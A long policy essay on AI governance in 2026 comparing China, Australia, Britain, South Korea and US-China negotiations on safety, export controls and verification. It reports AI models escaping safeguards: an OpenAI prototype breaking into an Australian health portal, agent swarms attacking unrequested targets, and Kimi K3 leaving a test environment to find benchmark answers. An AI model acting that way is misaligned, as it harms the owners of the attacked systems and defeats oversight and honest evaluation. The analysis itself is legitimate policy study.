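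The warning matters because officials across China read the journal for guidance on the Party's thinking. The editors evidently stood by it, since the journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). Some readers may still take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan also doesn't call for slower development.

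The proposed remedies are also far milder than the danger. Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic for governments that distrust each other, but it would do little about a model that escaped control next year. Qing Yuan also blames unilateral export controls, clearly meaning American ones, for damaging the trust needed for joint risk assessments.

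Some Chinese companies are working towards the kind of self-improvement that Qing Yuan fears. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The 2023 rules exempt research, so they wouldn't stop either company.

### Faster laws and new export controls

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Standards that apply from training onwards could close the gap left by the exemption for research. But the State Council included a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans and dropped it in 2025, so the new promise doesn't guarantee a law. The standards' effect will depend on whether they require tests for dangerous abilities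 and whether companies have to follow them.

The government has moved faster on exports. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state newspaper, explains that the draft would ban exports of:

- the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data;
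- AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information networks;
- some designs for advanced AI chips.

Other technologies on the list would need a licence. The controls would apply when a company installs a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China would therefore not restrict the kind of remote access that the US Commerce Department cut off in its June order against Anthropic. Some transfers have needed advance registration since the day the ministries published the draft (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)).

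Officials cited national security and the danger of "misuse and abuse" to explain the revision (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). They also described it as routine and not directed at any country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). The revision's contents fit the aim of protecting secrets and a technical lead better than the aim of preventing misuse. It exempts technology that companies have already published, although a hacker can use a published model as easily as a secret one.

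The draft could still be used to improve safety. It offers simplified licences for open-source exports, and officials could ask for evidence about dangerous abilities before granting one. This would let China check new open-weight models before anyone abroad could download them. The ministries haven't announced such a plan.

### What did caution cost Moonshot?

Moonshot took a rare precaution before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both before publishing the weights but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

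The company then compared versions on its own test. The model received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to build an attack that could run any code on the machine with the usual defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for four models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
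|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The removal doubled the failure rate but undid only a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The benefit is even smaller because attackers rarely depend on a single flaw. If a target had two flaws like those in the test, and success on one didn't affect the chance of success on the other, the released model would break in through at least one 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the unfiltered version.

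Moonshot also seems to have given up little by releasing the filtered version. According to Kimi's launch post, that version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. The full loss can't be measured without the unfiltered version's coding score, and the comparison Maier describes covers only hacking. On the hacking test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model, so Moonshot gave up first place among these open-weight models.

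One company's restraint therefore did little to limit what attackers could get, since they could download DeepSeek's model instead. Here the race argument applies to two companies in the same country, and Beijing could address it by making every open-weight developer remove the same material. Maier suggests the more modest step of asking other developers to publish the same comparison.

Removing training data also has limits that a rule couldn't fix. Anyone with the model's weights and enough computing power can train it on the missing security material, much of which is public. This takes more effort than removing the model's refusals, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could do it.

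In the AISI tests where it matched Mythos 5, K3.1 Pro attempted every task without any tampering, even after the removal, though neither model finished the hardest simulated network. A successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). If the removal reduced success in these networks as much as it did in Moonshot's test, it raised that cost by only about $4.

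Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open weights shouldn't extend the frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that defenders need good tools for checking old code. The principle is reasonable for limiting sudden jumps, but the level of hacking ability it allows rises each time an American company releases a more dangerous model, with no upper limit. Anthropic could also limit Mythos 5 to vetted users, an option Moonshot gave up for K3.1 Pro by publishing the weights.

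### Will China never slow down?

Chinese leaders will accept some delay in AI development to prevent a political danger. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot in 2023, when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Moonshot also accepted a model that was weaker in one respect, without any known order to do so. It is unknown whether Chinese leaders would accept delay to prevent a catastrophe, because no Chinese authority is known to have delayed a frontier model for that reason.

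China's spending gives the claim some support. In early 2025 China set up a state fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) for the AI industry, and Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) for AI and cloud computing over three years. Private investment is still much lower than in the United States, but Chinese companies have less access to capital and advanced chips, so the gap isn't evidence of caution.

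China's response to American calls for a slowdown is weaker evidence than it may seem that China would refuse to slow down. After Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, notes that Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could while staying ahead of China. Beijing could reject a plan to preserve its rival's lead and still accept one that limited both countries. In the same article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University argues that fear of China is pushing safety aside in American policy, and American supporters of caution make much the same complaint.

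### Is China the more cautious power?

People who consider China the more cautious power can point to its binding national rules on AI, which the United States lacks. An article in the journal *Nature* called China the world leader in AI governance, and China Media Project responded to it. It is fair to call China more cautious if caution means controlling what AI tells the public.

It is much less accurate for the gravest risks. Leading American companies voluntarily let the government test unreleased models, and they can block dangerous requests to their closed models. China has stricter written rules, but independent testers keep finding that its leading models help with attacks, and its companies publish the models' weights. Open-source AI has been part of China's national strategy since 2021, and Xi has promised to deepen it, so Beijing would have to change a policy it is proud of to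 restrict the release of those models.

The American record also makes the two countries hard to rank simply. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during tests, and Zhong cited the OpenAI case as proof that the US is lax. But Constantin reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. That did less harm than the break-in at Hugging Face, but both models got past the limits of their tests to find the answers. If K3 does the same on someone else's computer, Moonshot cannot switch it off.

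## What can countries without leading AI companies do?

Most governments buy frontier AI from American or Chinese companies and have no lead to protect. They can test models, choose which ones their staff use, and require developers to report accidents without slowing adoption much. They have far less influence over how a foreign company trains its next model. This matters because a model can do harm abroad before its release, as Australia learned in 2026.

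### A different choice

The race argument is weak for a country that mostly buys AI. If Australia delays a model's release there by a month, developers in California and Hangzhou carry on as before, and Australians lose a month of use. That loss can still be large. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, worth up to £38 billion of extra output each year. At those rates, a rule that delayed adoption across the whole British economy by three months would leave yearly output roughly £3 billion to £10 billion lower than it would have been. Losses of that size are a good reason not to delay useful software in general, but they are a weak argument against asking a handful of frontier developers for safety reports,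 because a hospital, for example, can keep using the models it already has.

A small country's rules also have less force abroad. A developer will follow a rule if its business in the country is worth more than the rule costs. In a hypothetical case, a company earns $1 billion of its $50 billion yearly revenue in one country. It would accept a reporting duty that costs $20 million, but it would leave rather than spend $3 billion to change its training worldwide. If five such countries demanded the change together, $5 billion in revenue would be at stake, and the company would probably agree. Revenue overstates what a company loses by leaving, but the example shows why small countries tend to ask for information and look for partners.

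Buyers also depend on decisions by the supplier's government. British testers and European companies lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 because of a US government order.

### Australia drops its guardrails

Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, along with a voluntary standard for businesses, according to Public Spectrum. The guardrails included testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. One option was an Australian AI Act similar to the EU's.

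The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) reports that a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta complained about the proposal in a submission on American trade policy. A country that exports little AI may therefore face tariffs on its other exports if it adopts an AI rule. No public evidence shows that the threat of tariffs decided the matter.

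Australia's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 left out the guardrails. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the government said it would rely on existing laws that apply to any technology, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, and add targeted laws where it found gaps.

In Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), Australian academics disagreed about the government's decision. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, supported it, arguing that it is almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney replied, in effect, that existing laws had already failed to protect the news media from digital platforms. Sue Keay of the University of New South Wales complained that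 the government had put no money into public computing power while other countries were "already sprinting to the finish line".

Chahl's objection is strong against a law covering the whole economy but weaker against one covering only frontier developers, whom legislators can identify by revenue and computing power, as California did.

### An institute without powers

The main new safety measure in Australia's plan was an AI Safety Institute, for which the government set aside A$29.9 million, according to The Nightly's *Government plan raises fears AI will exacerbate national security challenges*. Australia had promised an institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and The Strategist noted in April 2025 that Australia was the only signatory that had not kept its promise. Officials were still setting up the institute in May 2026, when Australia agreed to share testing methods and information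 with Britain (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026)).

Most of the known work of Australia's AI Safety Institute is research and cooperation. Its *About us* page describes joint tests with other countries of how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud. According to Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), the institute is also studying what happens when many AI agents interact, and how to keep their behaviour in line with users' goals. Anthropic agreed in March to share findings with the institute (Anthropic, 2026), but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* states only that the two sides "intend to cooperate".

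Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, doubts that the budget for Australia's institute is enough. She puts it at A$29.4 million over four years, compared with about A$460 million for Britain's institute in its 2025 spending review, A$11 million a year for Singapore's and A$50 million over five years for Canada's. Australia spends about as much per person as Canada and about a seventh as much as Singapore. But a thorough test of a model costs the same whatever the country's population, so small institutes get more for their money if they divide the tests among themselves and share the results.

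The plan is vague about hostile states. The government warned that AI would probably create "new and unknown threats" and left the most serious ones to the Department of Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police, but the safety chapter doesn't mention foreign interference by name. Mike Burgess, the head of the security service ASIO, was more direct, warning in 2025 that AI would help spread disinformation and deepfakes that weaken trust in institutions. ASIO also estimated that espionage cost Australia A$12.5 billion in 2023–24, but that figure covers spying of every kind, so it doesn't show how much AI adds to the danger.

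### The breach that changed the policy

In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and broke into a section of an Australian health statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, called the disclosure inadequate and also found fault with the government. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but these weren't designed to recognise a new kind of incident in which nobody had intended an attack. The government had said in the National AI Plan that existing procedures would guide its response to major AI incidents, but within a year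 those procedures had fallen short.

A test before release would have come too late to prevent the breach, because the model was still in training. A ban on Chinese software would not have helped either, because the developer was American and no foreign state was behind the intrusion.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had begun to change his AI policy before he learned of the breach. In July he announced an Office of AI in his own department and a law setting standards for data centres, due in parliament in early 2027 (Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). SBS reported that the Greens objected that the office would have no statutory powers, while the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said it would add bureaucracy and hinder AI adoption.

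On 10 November Albanese went much further, accepting all 18 of the review's recommendations and promising a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure throughout development and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. The announcement covers frontier developers, not the wider range of high-risk uses in the 2024 proposal, so businesses that only use AI should notice little difference.

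The rules will be hard to enforce against companies based abroad. The review recommended encouraging these companies to do research and training in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage. A parliamentary committee proposed requiring companies that train models in Australia to give security agencies early access, and placing independent experts inside leading companies (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). OpenAI is already involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney. A company with buildings and power contracts in a country is easier to fine than one that only sells subscriptions there, but a government that wants more data centres may hesitate to fine it.

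Reporting should be the easiest duty to impose, since OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reports of similar incidents.

### Britain tests first and legislates later

Britain has the expertise that Australia is trying to build. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading American and Chinese models, and other governments use its results. But the parliamentary committee points out that developers cooperate voluntarily. The institute can't insist on seeing a model before release, learn of every incident, or make a company act when they disagree about a danger.

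The government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models and has repeatedly put it off. It now wants an international agreement before a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

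- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham also offered other countries the institute's help. The institute had just warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

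A good reason to put the compact first is that most advanced models come from companies outside British jurisdiction, and an agreement that included their home governments would cover all of them. Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). But the plan gives the least willing government a veto over British safety law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

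Countries can close some of the gaps without a treaty. Under a cyber security bill that the British government intends to pass, hospitals, energy companies and other essential services would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an escaped AI model broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the model's developer would not. Britain could now require developers to report such incidents too, which would add little work for those that must already report incidents in California and the EU.

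### South Korea legislates and builds

South Korea chose to act early, passing its AI Basic Act in December 2024. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated material and manage the risks of systems used in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Large foreign providers, including any with a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a local representative whom officials can question and fine.

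The highest fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about 13 seconds. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law may burden local companies more than foreign ones, since 98% of South Korean AI start-ups in a December 2025 survey had not prepared for it. But it gives officials a legal right to ask foreign developers for information, a right that Britain's institute lacks.

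South Korea combined the law with an industrial programme. In 2025 it chose five teams to build national models and arranged for Nvidia to supply more than 260,000 advanced chips to the government and large companies. In January 2026 it dropped two of the teams, including one led by the internet company Naver, whose model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Even a rich country with strong technology companies found it hard to build a model without foreign components, and the national models still run on American chips.

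### Early action against DeepSeek

Several governments restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within weeks of its rise to worldwide popularity in January 2025.

| Government | What it did | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek on 30 January to stop handling Italians' data | Inadequate answers about what the company collected |
| Taiwan | Officials barred public bodies from using it, from 31 January | Data could reach China; censored answers |
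| Australia | Home Affairs ordered agencies on 4 February to remove it from government devices | Advice from security agencies, which the government didn't publish |
| South Korea | Ministries blocked it in February; the privacy regulator stopped new downloads for about ten weeks | Concern about data, which an investigation later supported |

These governments acted because Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services on request, and a foreign customer would probably never find out. None showed that Beijing had used DeepSeek to spy on them. China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing doesn't ask companies to collect data illegally.

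Some evidence came later, in April 2025, when South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The data included what users typed, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek had stopped sending the typed text by the time of the finding. The finding confirmed that DeepSeek had handled data carelessly, but it did not show that a state had read the data.

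An agency can keep its data at home by running DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers, but this doesn't protect it from flaws in what the model produces. The American security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 this way in 2025 and asked it to write programs. The code had serious flaws 19% of the time for ordinary requests and 27% of the time when CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the difference was probably an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

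The bans on government use of DeepSeek cost little. Staff could use other chatbots, and the public in Australia and Taiwan could still use DeepSeek. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's later V4 model suggest that an agency spending A$1 million a year on a comparable American model could have saved at most about A$530,000 by using V4. For departments that handle tax or health records, that is a reasonable price for avoiding a risk they can't measure. The case for banning private use is much weaker, because a ban would take a cheap tool from millions of people whose questions are mostly of no interest to foreign intelligence services.

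### What each option buys

| Option | Safety | Independence | Speed of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | Finds dangers in models it can examine | Own expertise, but developers control access | No delay if tests are voluntary |
| Procurement rules | Protect government data and systems | Less exposure to one foreign state, often more to another | Small loss of cheap tools |
| Mandatory incident reports | Faster response, including to models in training | Less reliance on a company's goodwill | Almost no delay |
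| Domestic computing capacity | Little by itself | Services can continue if a foreign host cuts them off | Faster, at high cost |
| Joint action | Most influence over how developers train | Shared with partners | Little delay to adoption, but slow to negotiate |

Computing capacity is by far the most expensive option. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would help pay for AI data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which it calls gigafactories. By November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was planning seven for about €30 billion, roughly a tenth of one year's private AI investment in the United States. Seven centres of that size would hold 700,000 chips, or 3.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted worldwide, though newer chips could double or triple that share.

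The gigafactories would make Europe less dependent on American data centres but not on American chips. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to some EU members, including Poland and Portugal. A country that already has its own chips is better off than one that rents them, because a new export control can block future deliveries but can't easily switch off chips that are already running.

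Owning computers also helps only if there is a good model to run on them. A country can download one instead of building it, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. A government that lost access to an American service could switch to a downloaded model that nobody abroad can turn off, and most office work would hardly suffer. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the cheapest protection against an American cutoff requires some trust in a Chinese developer. Europe's Mistral and other Western companies offer weaker models without that problem. For most buyers, a tested open-weight model and enough local computing power to run essential services would be better value than a national attempt to build a frontier model.

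Australia's government is building GovAI, a secure local platform on which agencies can run AI tools, and a parliamentary committee has recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use (Telecompaper, *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). Local technology companies want the government to go further. They told a Senate committee that Australia should build its own capability from the ground up and, if necessary, bypass free trade agreements to buy from Australian firms (Hendry 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). Buying locally would support those firms, but agencies could end up with worse tools at higher prices, and Australia's trading partners might retaliate.

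Australia, Britain, South Korea and the EU could start acting together without a G20 agreement. They could agree on one form and one deadline for incident reports, and accept one another's tests. A developer would then have less paperwork than under four separate systems, but would risk its business in all four places if it hid a breach. The group also supplies things that AI developers need. South Korean companies make much of the memory in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Threatening to withhold these supplies would invite retaliation and could hurt the group's own exporters first, but as a supplier it has reason to expect the American and Chinese governments to listen.

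## Can the United States and China slow down together?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has agreed to slow down. In a joint slowdown, each country would have to check how the other uses its data centres, and nobody has shown that inspectors can do this reliably without learning secrets. An agreement about things each side can see from outside is more realistic.

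### The call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Since then, AI has begun to speed up the development of new AI, and in the Hugging Face break-in a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

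The proposal has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such deals difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify it.

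Amodei wants to gain perhaps an extra year or two for safety research before models become critically dangerous, without having companies stop training models. But most estimates put China only three to eight months behind, so the democracies could not slow down that much on their own and expect to stay ahead. The plan therefore depends on the third step, which looks like the hardest.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably. That position was easy to take, because a company loses little by supporting a limit that would also bind its rivals.

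Washington was less receptive. Two days after the essay appeared, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". At the end of the month, he signed an accord with six AI companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later viewed the accord more favorably, because it encouraged other companies to take steps like the plan's first step.

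China's foreign ministry attacked the essay for its hostility to China, but the country's leaders were still willing to discuss AI. Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards when he visited the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). A few days later the ministry said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, although it wanted the United Nations to remain the main forum for global rules (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

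### What one company can settle

On 30 November Anthropic went further by itself. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

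Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a limit on how fast frontier AI advances. The first three resemble duties that some companies already have or have accepted, and only the last two are meant to slow developers down.

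A company can settle some practical questions for a government. If evaluators can work inside Anthropic for a year without leaking its methods, legislators will have a better answer to the objection that inspection exposes secrets. If the 14-day wait turns out to hinder research much less than researchers feared, or much more, it will help legislators to know that before they write such a wait into law.

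The six-week postponement can't settle how much risk the public should accept, require competitors to follow, or show whether Chinese developers have slowed down. The AI Futures Project estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so its main value is as an example.

Karpf objects to letting any company set the pace, especially Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The suspicion is reasonable, since a limit that slowed every company equally would leave Anthropic in front. But that limit would probably reduce the risk to everyone, and Anthropic would lose time that its competitors could use. Anthropic's conflict of interest is a reason for officials to write the rules themselves, but it doesn't justify having no rules.

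### What Trump and Xi agreed

In September the two governments added AI to their regular trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

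The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology. China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" in its own version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference in name is harmless, but it suggests that the two sides had defined little about the dialogue.

The incident channel has the same weakness. Neither government has explained which incidents would justify using it or what a warning would contain, a gap Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Seven weeks later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). These details matter because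 a warning can go unread for hours. When OpenAI notified Australia of its model's intrusion, it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

The agreement does not limit training, chips or releases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated much of it, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This exchange would be useful, but it involves no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

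The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that "minimum guardrails" would be good, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither leader's account mentions a session of the dialogue.

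Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond a 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But compliance would be very hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look the same as one that doesn't. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

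### What inspectors would have to check

A limit on AI development is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes ten methods, ranging from satellite images to chips that report on their own use. The table groups such methods by what they would check.

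| What to check | Available methods | What they would miss | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, customs data, serial numbers, location checks | Smuggled chips and those from undeclared factories | Military buyers and supply routes |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power use, visits | Small sites, and what the computers are doing | Layouts that would help a saboteur |
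| Training runs | Records of computing use, sample checks of the training | Runs on undeclared chips | Training data and methods |
| Deployed models | Dangerous-capability tests, digital fingerprints of the weights | Models that a company uses only internally | Customers' data and the model's hacking abilities |

Chips are the best place to begin checking a joint slowdown, because few companies can make advanced ones. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. This works only for registered chips that still hold their secret key. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 660,000 H100s. If a developer could gather them all in one network and use them at 40% of their full speed,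 they could carry out 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold for a frontier model, in about six weeks.

**Data centres.** A network of a hundred thousand H100s would be hard to hide. With cooling, it needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. A thousand chips need only about 1.4 megawatts and fit in an ordinary building. A country could try to spread a training run across many such buildings, though training would be slower and more complicated. Satellite images wouldn't show what kind of work the chips in each building were doing.

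*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to inspect training runs. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and the developer keeps a record of the training. Inspectors later repeat short pieces of the recorded training to check that the resulting weights match the saved fingerprints. They can do this for a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips in a data centre are doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

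Inspectors who repeated the training would see the developer's data and methods. The two countries could instead run the check on a sealed computer that neither can remove or alter, and that reports only whether the record is true. But both would have to trust the computer, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. A newer difficulty is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to produce attempts at a task, which looks much like serving customers.

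A fixed limit on computing power for training would also weaken over time. If better methods cut the amount needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years a run just under the limit would produce a model that once needed nine times as much. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or add tests of what models can do.

A digital fingerprint can show that the model deployed on a company's servers is the one that testers examined, without revealing the weights. But the most worrying use of a new model may be inside the company, to build the next one. The only proposed check on that use is the evaluators Amodei wants to embed in companies. American and Chinese companies would be very reluctant to let the other country's government choose those evaluators.

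The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals often fail to agree on arms control, even when both would gain, because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal how to attack the country that allows it. With AI, inspections also create a risk of theft.

### Cooperation without slowing down

The least demanding proposal is to cooperate on shared dangers and let the race continue, which is roughly Bessent's policy. The two countries would warn each other when a model escaped, compare testing methods, and perhaps share information about criminals who use AI, none of which would require inspections.

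Such cooperation has an obvious weakness: it does nothing about the pressure to cut corners. Governments could also use friendly talks as a substitute for a limit they don't want. Some cooperation might even help a rival, since a good test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack.

The best reply is that an accident could start a conflict while the two sides argue about limits. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Officials in Beijing would have to decide within hours whether the United States had attacked them. A quick warning, with technical details that let Chinese engineers shut the agents out, would make a harmful response less likely. Beijing couldn't be sure the warning was honest, because a real attacker might also call its attack an accident, but it would be in a better position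 than without one. The two countries can reduce the other risk by sharing how they run tests but not the test questions.

### A verified limit on both countries

Others want both countries to accept a limit and let outsiders check it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a draft treaty of this kind in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require monitoring of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. That is much closer to a halt than to Amodei's slower pace. A milder treaty could allow larger runs but limit how quickly they grow.

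The main objection is that a country that kept to the agreement would fall behind one that cheated. An American president who accepted a limit that China evaded might give up the lead and discover it too late.

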